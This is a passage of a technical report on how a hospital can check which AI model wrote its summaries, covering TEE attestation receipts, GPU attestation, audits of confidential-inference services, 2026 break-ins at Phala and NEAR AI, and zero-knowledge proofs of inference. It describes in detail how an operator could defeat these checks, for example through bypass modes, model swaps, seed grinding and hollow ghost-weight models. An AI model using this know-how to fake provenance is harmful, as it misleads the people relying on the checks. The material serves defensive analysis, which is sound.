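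A diverted connection could expose the patient's record, but it does less damage to the claim about origin, because the malicious machine can't sign for the attested machine unless somebody has stolen *k*. The malicious machine could forward the request to the attested machine and pass back a genuine receipt, but then M did write the summary.

### A draft format for receipts

Borys Tsyrulnikov (2026) turned the idea into a file format in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*. Tsyrulnikov works at Cyntrisec, which has built software to issue and check these receipts. The document is an Internet-Draft, an IETF working paper that expires after at most six months. The second version, dated 12 March 2026, was due to expire on 13 September.

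A receipt has sixteen required fields and two optional ones, one of which is the nonce. The required fields include the time, a copy of some of the TEE's measurements, and hashes of the weights, request, response and attestation report. The receipt also gives a readable name for the model, which the hospital should ignore because the operator chooses it. A running count reveals missing receipts. In Tsyrulnikov's sample receipt, a small model named minilm-l6-v2 answers the first request of a session in 77 milliseconds.

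The request and response hashes cover the exact bytes that entered and left the software in the TEE. If a gateway reformats the hospital's request on the way, the hashes won't match, even if the wording is the same. But the same strictness lets the hospital notice if B adds a system prompt before the request reaches the TEE.

If the software inside the TEE adds the prompt, however, the request hash stays the same, and the hospital has to look for the prompt in the measured software. The format has no field for a system prompt, a tokenizer, an adapter or sampling settings. Its model hash covers only the weights, one of the six parts of M's full identity.

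Hashing also does little to conceal short texts. If M's whole answer is "yes" or "no", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and see which hash matches. Tsyrulnikov warns operators about this. A hospital that asks M for yes-or-no diagnoses should therefore keep its receipts confidential.

The time in the receipt is weaker evidence than it looks. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, software inside the TEE takes the time from the host machine, whose clock B could set wrong. The nonce lets the hospital use its own clock to limit when the signing could have happened. If the hospital sent *n* at 14:01:50 and received the receipt at 14:02:05, the software signed the receipt during those fifteen seconds.

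A verifier checks a receipt in four layers. It parses the file, verifies the signature, confirms that each field has a legal form, and applies its own policy. The policy layer compares the model hash with an expected value only if somebody has configured that check. A verifier with no policy would accept a well-formed receipt for any model. Tsyrulnikov supplies eight invalid receipts for testing, and four fail only at the policy layer: one has the wrong model, one has the wrong platform, one has the wrong nonce, and one is too old.

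None of the eight checks shows whether the key *k* was ever inside a TEE. Tsyrulnikov leaves that to platform-specific procedures, since Amazon's attestation documents have a field for a public key, while software on Intel's TDX usually puts the key's hash in the free field. If a verifier skips this step, a receipt signed on a laptop could cite a genuine attestation report from someone else's TEE and pass all four layers.

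One goal of the first version of Tsyrulnikov's draft, also from March, was to let anyone with the public key verify a receipt without special tools for TEEs. That version only recommended checking the attestation report. The second version requires anyone who wants assurance about the TEE to check it. The change was needed because a public key alone can verify little beyond the signature.

Cyntrisec has tested the format end to end on three platforms, including one with an Nvidia H100 GPU. It also wrote a second, independent checking program, but the same team wrote both programs, so the programs may share misunderstandings. A rival's implementation would be better evidence that the draft is clear.

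### Four cases on an emulated module

Sokolov's trial on an emulated Trusted Platform Module tied outputs to hardware more directly than a receipt does. The trial used no separate signing key because the module's own report covered the outcome. Sokolov tested four cases and gave a verdict on each.

| Case | What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Nothing | Attested |
| Swapped model | The value that stood for the model | Contested: the signature is valid, but the register doesn't match |
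| Replayed quote | The nonce, so that the report was out of date | Expired |
| Forged outcome | The agent's recorded outcome | Rejected |

"Contested" is the most useful of these verdicts because it means there is evidence that contradicts the operator's claim, whereas an operator can always blame missing evidence on a fault. The agent's own log still shows no problem, because the agent's software wrote it.

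The trial covered only one way of failing in each case. For example, Sokolov didn't test whether a lapsed certificate also produces the verdict "expired", as it should. The hospital can conclude only that the comparisons work as intended when somebody makes them.

Sokolov also considers what the binding means when a model's output is random. The binding ties a particular output to a particular state of the machine, but a third party can't rerun the model and expect the same text. To make that possible, the machine would have to record the settings and exact state of its random-number generator when generation began, and the third party would need an identical numerical setup. The hospital's claim doesn't require a rerun, because the hospital needs to know only that M wrote this summary, even if M could have written others.

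### Joining the GPU to the CPU

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs. A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the report from the CPU's TEE doesn't cover it. Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode and produce their own attestation reports.

To join the two devices, software in the CPU's TEE sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report. It checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware, and confirms that the GPU is in its production confidential mode. It then sets up an encrypted channel so that B can't read or change what passes between the chips. It should load the model only after completing these steps.

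In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the attested software includes a program that checks the GPU and a gate that keeps vLLM, a widely used model server, from starting until the checks succeed. The hospital then needs only the CPU's report. If the measurement in it matches, the approved gate was in place and wouldn't have let the model start without a protected GPU. The hospital still has to trust that the gate's code is correct.

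The hospital could instead ask for both reports and check them itself. It would then need evidence that they came from the same machine. The software in the CPU's TEE can provide this by including the GPU's report, *R*_G, in the free field:

free field = H(*K* ‖ H(*R*_G))

Putting the same nonce in both reports is a weaker link. It shows that both reports are recent, but a CPU in one rack and a GPU in another could each sign the same nonce.

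If the approved software doesn't check which GPU it is using, B could show the hospital a genuine report from a protected GPU while the computation runs on an ordinary one. B controls the ordinary GPU, so it can read the patient's record there, change the results, or put different weights in its memory. The receipt would still contain the right H(*W*), because the software on the CPU hashed the right file before sending it to the GPU.

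The draft receipt format doesn't close this gap. It defines measurements for Nitro Enclaves and TDX, which are both CPU technologies, so even a receipt from Cyntrisec's H100 machine has no field for the GPU's measurements. The receipt also copies only two of TDX's four registers for software loaded after start-up, so the hospital has to read the full attestation report to see the other two.

*FlashProve-Next* notes that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, both of which run large models. If B used either, the hospital would get a report on the CPU but not on the chip that ran the model.

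### When attested software doesn't do what its makers claim

The checks so far concern which software ran, so the hospital must still assume that the software behaves as its makers claim, for instance that it computes with the same weights it hashed. Tsyrulnikov concedes that malicious or misconfigured software in a TEE can still issue a valid receipt.

Daniel Kang's research group at the University of Illinois tested this assumption in *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, an audit of six TEE-based systems for running AI models. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) reports that the audit found nine recurring classes of failure. In one, verification could succeed even though the model didn't match. In another, nobody checked the generation settings, which can change an answer as much as changing the model can. In a third, the GPU problem, verification could succeed without evidence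 that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference.

Kang concludes that in such cases a successful verification didn't establish that the service had performed the computation the user approved. The audit is evidence of how an operator could cheat undetected, not that any of the six operators did. Six systems are also too few to estimate how common each failure is. But all three examples concern the link between a model and its output, which is what the hospital is paying for.

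Two other reviews found problems in the same place. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 issues in Meta's system, eight of them high-severity. Its first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement. If the software reads a file or setting that the hardware didn't measure, B can choose what it contains without changing the report.

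Measured software can have a related weakness. Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program that encrypts prompts for the AI service Venice, examined the machines behind the service in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026). Prompts first reached a gateway that Phala operated in a TEE. The gateway ran a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for putting applications in TEEs, and built its own program at start-up using files kept from earlier runs. The hardware had therefore measured the instructions for building the program that handled the prompts, but not the exact program.

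### Two break-ins in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three providers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers, removed 125 endpoints from its list of services eligible for zero data retention, a promise to keep no customer data.

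Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala runs models only in TEEs, so its protection should have stopped the theft. According to Miller, who cites Phala's incident report, the server the attackers reached was in a developer bypass mode. They also had to get in through systems that the TEE didn't protect, and they used Phala's monitoring dashboard to do so. Kang adds that the TEE hardware worked as designed while the attacker could read requests. The two accounts are compatible, since working hardware offers little protection to a server whose software bypasses it.

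According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), on 1 June the company fixed a flaw in its cloud interface that had let an attacker change some customers' protected machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customers' own software and may have read the customers' decrypted secrets. The notice was Phala's second disclosure in six months.

The second November break-in was at NEAR AI, which also sells access to models running in TEEs. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program the company uses to serve models, that let an attacker run code on one inference server. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode.

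From that server, the attacker moved to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The attacker also reached 18 AI agents running outside any TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored private chats. It fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials, and said it would now examine the software inside the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

According to Miller, the attack was possible partly because NEAR AI hadn't set the password that is supposed to protect SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let outside requests reach the administrative functions. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had pointed out the missing password in August but overlooked both of the bugs that the attacker used.

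That function matters to the hospital even if nobody breaks in. If B can update the weights while the server is running, a hash computed at start-up may no longer match the model in use. The approved software would have to disable the function or rehash the weights after each update.

A strict check might have caught Phala's bypass mode, because a server in that mode should have a different measurement or different settings from an approved one. No such check would have caught NEAR AI's flaw, because the vulnerable version of SGLang was part of the software that NEAR AI meant to run, so the measurement would have been correct throughout the attack.

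Both companies reported stolen data but no altered answers, so the incidents are direct evidence only about secrecy. They are still relevant to the hospital's claim. In the arrangement Miller describes, a proxy inside the TEE decrypts each request and passes it to the model server. If the proxy also signs the receipts, an attacker who controls the model server can, without stealing *k* or forging an attestation key, return any text and have the proxy sign it as M's output.

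More auditing would help, and there has been little so far. Both companies' systems depend on dstack. For zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), two consultants spent less than three weeks on parts of its code. Miller knows of no other professional audit of this software, and volunteers who read the code have overlooked serious flaws, including one in Venice's encryption.

### Proving what the code does

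Kang proposes proving mathematically that the attested software behaves as it should. Even a careful audit examines only some of a program's executions. In formal verification, a researcher states a property precisely and constructs a computer-checkable proof that it holds for every execution the mathematical model covers. Attestation then only needs to show that the machine is running the program that was proved correct.

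Kang describes two such systems under the name Confine. The first, Verity, covers a service that runs Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Kang's group proved that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. The first property is hard to guarantee because a language model stores intermediate results in a cache as it writes. If intermediate results from one patient's summary stay in the cache, they can influence the next patient's summary even if the program never reads memory it shouldn't.

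The second system, Bastion, starts from llama2.c, an existing program of about 700 lines that runs language models. Working with the company Intrinsic Technologies, the group proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write its output only to one designated channel. The proof holds for any weights arranged like those of Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. It is a strong result about secrecy, but the hospital can't use it to establish which model produced an output, because it also holds for the wrong weights with the same arrangement. The hospital needs Verity's theorem about the approved model for that.

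These systems are very small by commercial standards. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters, while Anthropic, in a design paper on confidential inference, puts today's largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. A model with one trillion parameters is more than 1,600 times as large as Qwen3-0.6B. The serving software is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters. A production server such as SGLang handles many users at once, spreads a model over several GPUs, and changes every few weeks, and each change can invalidate part of a proof. The number of parameters matters less because a proof about a program can cover any values of the weights, as Bastion's does.

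In the November break-ins, a proof that a server never runs request data as code would have ruled out the kind of flaw that NEAR AI had in SGLang. It wouldn't have helped Phala, whose server was in the wrong mode, because a proof about a program doesn't apply to a machine that bypasses the program. The proof also has to be about the right property. Proving that answers are correct would not reveal the leak in Kang's example, where an approved program returns the correct answer but also logs the prompt where the operator can read it.

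Formal verification can narrow the gap between what the hardware attests and what the hospital wants to know, if the theorem covers the whole path from the weights to the signature. For now, the theorem covers that path for a model that few hospitals would choose for discharge summaries.

### Private inference at the large laboratories

The companies that run models in TEEs today are mostly small. Miller estimates that TEE providers together process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day. Apple and Meta are exceptions, with TEE-based systems for their own products.

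Ansari looked at four large vendors in September 2026 and found that none offered inference in a TEE through its standard developer API. Google and Amazon sold the underlying protected machines, but they did not provide attestation with answers from Gemini or from models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no TEE inference service, though both had by then published papers on how one might work. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

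If OpenAI releases a private inference service, the hospital may still lack evidence of an output's origin. Private inference needs an attested machine that can decrypt the prompt, but the machine doesn't have to sign anything about its answer. To provide that evidence, OpenAI would also have to issue receipts and publish a commitment for each model.

It would also have to help outsiders establish the reference values. NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service, so anyone with the skill can work out what the measurement should be. A laboratory that keeps its serving software secret would need to let an independent auditor inspect it or ask customers to take the laboratory's word for the measurement. Ansari thinks that the hardware is ready and that vendors could adapt their services if a regulator required TEE-based inference within two to three years.

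## Cryptographic proofs in place of hardware trust

A receipt is only as trustworthy as a chip in B's building, but a zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't depend on trusting a chip. B runs M and constructs a file that the hospital can check with ordinary software, regardless of who made the machine or who can enter the server room.

### The statement that B proves

Company A publishes a commitment *C* to M's weights and describes M's architecture. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, B then proves this statement:

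there are weights *W* that open *C*, and the declared architecture, run with *W* on input *x* with seed *s*, gives *y*

Weights *W* open a commitment *C* if *C* was made from them, which for a hash means that H(*W*) = *C*. The seed *s* is the number the software uses to generate its random choices when it samples tokens, so fixing it leaves M only one possible answer to each prompt. Soundness means that B has only a negligible chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement, which protects the hospital. Zero knowledge protects company A, because the hospital learns nothing about *W* beyond what *y* reveals.

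*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system whose statement also includes a rule about where the answer ends. Without that rule, the first half of a valid summary would be valid too, and B could save money by stopping before the list of allergies. The statement also covers every token that M read, so B can't add a system prompt without the hospital seeing it.

### Checking one matrix product

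Most of M's computation is matrix multiplication. In a small example, the numbers entering a layer form a matrix X with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the layer's weights form a matrix V with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product Z = XV has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). B claims to have computed Z, and the hospital wants to check the claim without repeating the multiplication.

The hospital picks two random numbers, say 2 for the rows and 3 for the columns, and uses them to mix Z into a single value. To mix two rows with a number *u*, it adds (1 − *u*) times the first to *u* times the second. With *u* = 2, the two rows of Z become the single row (67, 78). Mixing those two entries with 3 gives −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100.

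If Z is right, mixing X's rows and V's columns in the same way must give the same value. X's rows become (5, 6), V's columns become (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If B had written 51 instead of 50, the mixed value of Z would have been 106.

That last sum has only two terms, but in a real model it has thousands. The sumcheck protocol spares the hospital from adding them up. B sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms:

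g(t) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t²

The hospital checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks another random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. This reduces the claim about a sum to a claim about one point, where the two factors should be 5 + 4 = 9 and 8 + 8 = 16. Their product is 144, which matches g(4).

Suppose B lies about Z and needs a total of 106. It can send 43 + 18t + 2t², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. But at t = 4 this polynomial gives 147, while the correct value is 9 × 16 = 144. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, so B escapes detection only if the hospital happens to pick one of those points.

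Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime *p*, which gives the hospital *p* numbers to choose from. The chance that the first mixing hides an error in Z is at most 2/*p*, and the chance that the false quadratic goes undetected is also at most 2/*p*. With Sable's prime of about 2.1 billion, these chances would add up to at most about one in 500 million. That is too high for a proof with many thousands of such steps, so Sable draws these random numbers from a larger set of about 2¹²⁴ elements.

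Larger matrices need more rounds. In the protocol described in *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), B sends a new polynomial each round, and the hospital replies with a new random number. Each round halves the number of terms. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but twelve rounds reduce the check to a single point.

The hospital must still check both factors at that point. For the weights, B opens the commitment at the chosen point, which proves one mixed value without revealing the rest. The other factor comes from the preceding layer's output, so the hospital must next check a claim about that layer. The check continues backwards, layer by layer, from the summary to the prompt, which the hospital already has.

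Some steps, such as rounding, aren't sums of products. For these, the proof system supplies a table of permitted input-output pairs, and B shows that every pair it used appears there. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries.

B can avoid exchanging thousands of messages with the hospital by hashing everything sent so far at each step and using the result as the random number. B can't predict the hash before choosing its own message, so the whole exchange fits in a file that anyone can check later.

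### Why the model has to change

M normally computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of addition on a GPU depends on the program (the kernel) and on how many requests B is processing in the same batch, so other customers' requests can change M's answer to the hospital.

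A proof requires a computation with exactly one correct result, so Sable replaces the model with a function that uses only integers and specifies how every value is rounded. B has to serve that function to the hospital, because a proof about the integer version is not evidence about text generated by the floating-point version.

The change makes the model somewhat less accurate. On Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit floating-point copy. The integer version's MMLU score was 81.8%, down from 83.2% for the original. Solberg also found a change of style with Qwen3-32B. In the integer version, 527 of 1,319 answers to maths problems began with thinking aloud, compared with 92 in the original. Company A would have to test and list the integer version separately, as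 it would an 8-bit copy.

*FlashProve-Next*, by contrast, leaves the operator's floating-point software unchanged, so its checks must accept the rounding differences of an honest machine. Across five models, the checks wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. They also caught all fourteen cases in a test of cheating, but fourteen is a small number, and a check that tolerates rounding may also tolerate deliberate changes of the same size. The largest complete model with a full proving time in the paper's summary of results is Qwen3-0.6B, at 450 seconds.

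### What proofs have cost

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a computation by LLaMa-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 2,048 tokens. The proof was only about 200 kilobytes. Systems from 2026 differ widely in what they prove, what hardware they run on, and how much of the reported result was measured.

For each layer, NanoZK makes one proof for attention, which combines information from different tokens, and another for the MLP, which processes each token separately. Hashes link the proofs in order. Wang measured whole layers on a CPU only up to one-sixth the width of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The figure of about 14 minutes for the full model is a projection for a GPU.

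zkComposer also divides the proof, so that a machine can work on several pieces at once. Sanjaya and colleagues found that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens of GPT-2 on a machine with 192 processor cores, although GPT-2 itself took less than a tenth of a second. More than 16 threads hardly helped, because they spent their time waiting for memory. Dividing the work made proving up to 6.84 times as fast. If that best case applied to the 64-token proof, it would take about 22 seconds.

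Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve works on a much larger scale, proving computations by Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for any one token. A customer can check a proof in about 17 seconds, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The older VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model and 17.7 hours to check the 93.6-gigabyte proof, although it ran on a weaker machine and proved a different task.

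| System | Model and length | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 s on an A100 GPU | About 200 KB | — |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | About 14 min (GPU projection) | About 83 KB | 22 ms per MLP part; 3.4 s per attention part at a third of the full width |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | Up to 6.84 times less than zkGPT | — | — |
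| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s on an H100 GPU | 18.8 MB per request | About 17 s on 24 CPU threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one CPU core |

The proving times of zkLLM, FlashProve and Sable are roughly comparable after dividing by the number of parameters used and the number of tokens. For zkLLM, this gives

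803 s ÷ (13 × 10⁹ × 2,048) ≈ 30 picoseconds

The same calculation gives 0.69 picoseconds for Sable and 0.56 for FlashProve. Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from faster GPUs. The GPT-2 figures don't belong in this comparison because one is a projection and the other is a ratio to another system's time.

Even where the figures are comparable, the hospital gets different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. It can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof exposes a few scattered values derived from the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. Company A keeps M's weights secret, so B couldn't use Sable for M, whereas FlashProve hides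 the weights.

Both systems still add a large overhead to each answer. Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable takes 50 times as long as computing the answer with its own integer engine, and about 90 times as long as computing it on a standard 8-bit server. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents per request. Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

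The hospital could reduce the bill by requesting proofs for only a random sample of summaries, chosen after they have all arrived. If proving a summary takes 50 times as much computing as producing it, auditing 2% of summaries roughly doubles the total computing cost. If B swaps models on 10% of requests, 40 audits will catch it with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. The other 98% of summaries would have no individual proofs, so the hospital would not find out about a bad one among them.

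### Sampling the computation instead of proving it

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts B's work from minutes to milliseconds by having the hospital check only a small part of the computation. B commits to the execution trace, the list of every intermediate value that M computed. The hospital picks a random value in the output, and B reveals it along with all the values that fed into it. The hospital recalculates the chosen value using M's committed weights. It then picks one of the values that fed into it at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

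Checking isolated values chosen at random turned out to be weaker than checking a path from output to input, which crosses every layer. When another model had produced the trace, the differences tended to appear only in late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passed.

Checking one path can still miss the error. If a tenth of the paths pass through an inconsistent value, a single check catches B 10% of the time, and the hospital needs to check 44 independent paths to catch it 99% of the time. Cryptography does not guarantee that fraction. The protocol relies on the statistical assumption that models whose outputs differ substantially also differ in many of their intermediate values, which Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation.

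Experiments on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B support the assumption. The test always distinguished models with very different behaviour, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. The paper acknowledges that it is only a conjecture that no better forgery exists, and a cleverer attacker could refute it without breaking any cipher.

The guarantee covers only substantially different models, so it excludes the swaps B would find most tempting, such as an 8-bit copy of M or last year's version. The protocol also reveals some of the model's internal values, which company A may not accept. It is better suited to repeated audits of an operator that could lose its contract than to proving the origin of one summary.

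### What a full proof still assumes

Cryptographic proofs replace trust in the chip maker with assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. NanoZK is secure only if nobody can compute discrete logarithms in the group it uses, which a large quantum computer could do. Sable relies on hash functions instead. Its analysis gives each attempt a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, so an attacker who made 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion. Neither probability accounts for flaws in the underlying algorithms, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December.

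Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, and the hospital couldn't tell. NanoZK needs no such setup, and Sable builds its commitments from public hash functions.

The next component is the circuit, the list of equations that represents the model's computation. A proof shows that B satisfied the equations, so they must describe M correctly. This is difficult because modular arithmetic treats some different numbers as equal. Modulo 97, for example, 100 and 3 are the same number, so 3 would also satisfy an equation meant to require 100. Sable adds limits that keep every quantity below the prime. To test them, Solberg built a forgery that changed every token a small model generated. The system rejected it, but would have accepted it if one of the limits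 had been slightly too loose.

The checking program could also contain mistakes, even if the protocol is sound. FlashProve proves its protocol correct by computer but only tests the programs that carry it out.

If B could choose the seed *s*, it could run M with many seeds and send the shortest summary. Every candidate would be a genuine output of M, so the proof would pass. Sable therefore derives the seed from the hospital's nonce, the commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. B could still pretend to be unavailable until a nonce gave a summary it liked, so the hospital should count refusals. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which makes its proofs less useful for a model that normally samples its answers.

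Finally, *C* must be the commitment to the model that the hospital approved. For an open model, anyone can recompute it from the published weights. For M, the hospital has to get it from company A, or from a registry that got it from company A. Solberg warns that the commitment and the circuit's constants must never come from the server that makes the proof, because a server that chooses the constants can change the function.

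### A large model with a small one inside

A proof can give a false impression of the model even when its circuit is correct and its commitment is unbroken. *Hollow-LLM Attack*, from July 2026, considers a provider that advertises a large architecture, keeps the weights private and publishes only a commitment to them. The statement being proved is that there are weights meeting certain conditions, none of which requires the weights to do anything useful.

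A transformer layer adds a correction to its input, so a layer whose weights make the correction zero passes its input on unchanged. A model could have 80 layers, of which 20 contain a small working model and 60 do nothing. The output satisfies the equations for all 80 layers, so the proof is valid. But the provider knows which layers it can skip and answers customers with about a quarter of the computation. The paper calls the idle values ghost weights. It also describes how to widen a model while confining the real computation to a small part of it.

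The proof correctly shows that the committed weights produce the output, but it is a mistake to read it as evidence of effort. The paper finds this mistake in public explanations of the technology. For example, a glossary from the hardware-wallet company Ledger says that the certificate contains details such as the model's size. The proofs for a hollow model and a full one look alike, and the customer can't see the difference because the weights are hidden.

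The paper suggests behavioural tests, comparisons with a reference model, and telemetry (measurements from the machines as they work) as possible defences, but doesn't test them. According to the paper, these would probably catch only aggressive exaggeration. It also calls for protections that would tie a correct output to a verifiable amount of work. The attack doesn't apply to models with public weights or to deployments that bind the commitment to a known reference model.

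The hospital's arrangement is close to that last case. Company A publishes *C*, so B can't put a small model inside M without changing the commitment. Company A itself could have exaggerated M's size, but the claim that M wrote the summary would still be true. And if the hospital tested the model behind *C*, its decision rests on how that model performed, whatever its real size.

The attack does more damage when model size determines the price or the legal duties, or when the hospital relied on published test results for a different model. Trusted hardware wouldn't expose the exaggeration either, since a TEE can hash ghost weights like any others. But if the attested software ran every layer as written, the provider would save nothing by including them.

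### Comparing the assumptions

The hospital can verify less with a proof than with a receipt. The proof ties the summary to *C*, but B could have made it on any machine, in any country. The hospital's nonce shows that B made the proof after the request, but not that M finished the summary at 14:02. Proofs also leave the patient's record exposed to B. Wang states that NanoZK hides the prompt from outside auditors but not from the provider that runs the model. A working TEE is supposed to hide the prompt from the provider as well.

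| What the hospital must assume | TEE with signed receipts | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker is honest and its endorsements are true | Yes | No |
| Attestation keys are still secret, and B can't defeat the chip physically | Yes | No |
| The cryptography is sound | Yes: signatures, hashes and memory encryption | Yes: hashes or discrete logarithms, depending on the system |
| Nobody kept the secret from a trusted setup | No | Only for some systems |
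| The software behaves as its makers claim | Yes: everything from loading the weights to signing the answer | Yes: the circuit and the checking program |
| Random sampling is fair | Yes: the attested software must draw the random numbers | Yes, unless the proof covers sampling with a seed that B can't choose |
| The commitment belongs to the M that the hospital approved | Yes | Yes |
| An integer version of M is good enough for the work | No | Yes, for systems such as Sable and FlashProve |
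| B won't misuse the patient's record | No, if the TEE and its software work | Yes |

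## Trust in the chip maker

The hospital's receipt is good evidence only if the key that signed the attestation report is inside a genuine chip, and the hospital can rely only on the chip maker's endorsement for that. AMD, Intel and Nvidia arrange their keys differently, so they have different powers over the evidence.

### AMD: a secret in the fuses

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for running protected virtual machines, relies on a 256-bit secret called the root seed, which AMD stores in each processor's fuses during manufacture. Each fuse holds one bit, which the chip can permanently change from 0 to 1. When the machine starts, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, reads the seed and derives the attestation key from it.

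The key depends on the firmware version because of a weakness in AMD's earlier chips, which had one fixed attestation key each. As Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), an attacker could reinstall an old, flawed version of the firmware, use the flaw to extract the key, and then forge reports for any version. SEV-SNP gives each version its own key. Call the root seed s₂₅₅. The chip computes

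s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), …, s₀ = H(s₁)

and gives firmware with version number *v* only the value sᵥ. Version 3 gets the result of hashing the seed 252 times, and version 4 the result of hashing it 251 times. An attacker who steals s₃ can hash it to get the values for versions 2, 1 and 0, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get s₄. The chip repeats this process for three layers of updatable code, and the final value determines the attestation key.

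*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the certificates above that key. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip at each firmware version. AMD keeps the root key in dedicated security hardware and uses it only to sign intermediate keys. The hospital should store its own copy of the root certificate rather than download one for each check, because an attacker on the network could replace the download.

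To check a report, a verifier sends the chip's identifier and firmware version to AMD's certificate service, which returns the matching certificate. The service does this without contacting the chip, even if the firmware is years newer than the chip. AMD must therefore have calculated each chip's public keys in advance, or kept the chip's seed or values derived from it. Three version numbers from 0 to 255 allow almost 17 million keys per chip, so it seems more likely that AMD keeps the seeds or values derived from them. Anyone who stole these secrets could forge reports from any of the chips they belong to.

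AMD can revoke a chip's certificate, but it can't give the chip a new seed, because the fuses that store the seed can't be reset. It has more control over the alternative keys for cloud providers that don't want reports to identify individual chips. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD holds the seeds for these keys. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes how providers request certificates and chained values called "hash sticks" from AMD.

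### Intel and Nvidia

Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has an extra key in the chain. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how a separate protected program on the machine, the Quoting Enclave, signs the report with an attestation key. The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the PCK. In principle, a machine that loses its attestation key can make another without Intel's help, but if the PCK leaks, as it has to researchers with physical access to the memory bus, only Intel can certify a replacement.

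Nvidia's data-centre GPUs carry a device identity key. Each time a GPU starts, it generates an attestation key and signs the public half with the identity key. The verifier uses Nvidia's online status service to check whether any certificate in the GPU's certificate chain has been revoked. It also downloads reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware from another Nvidia service and compares them with the GPU's attestation report.

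Nvidia therefore supplies both the endorsement and the reference values that the verifier checks the firmware against. If Nvidia approved malicious firmware, it could also publish reference values that let that firmware pass. Nvidia's services also have to be reachable. When the status service is down, the verifier must either reject an uncompromised GPU or skip the check.

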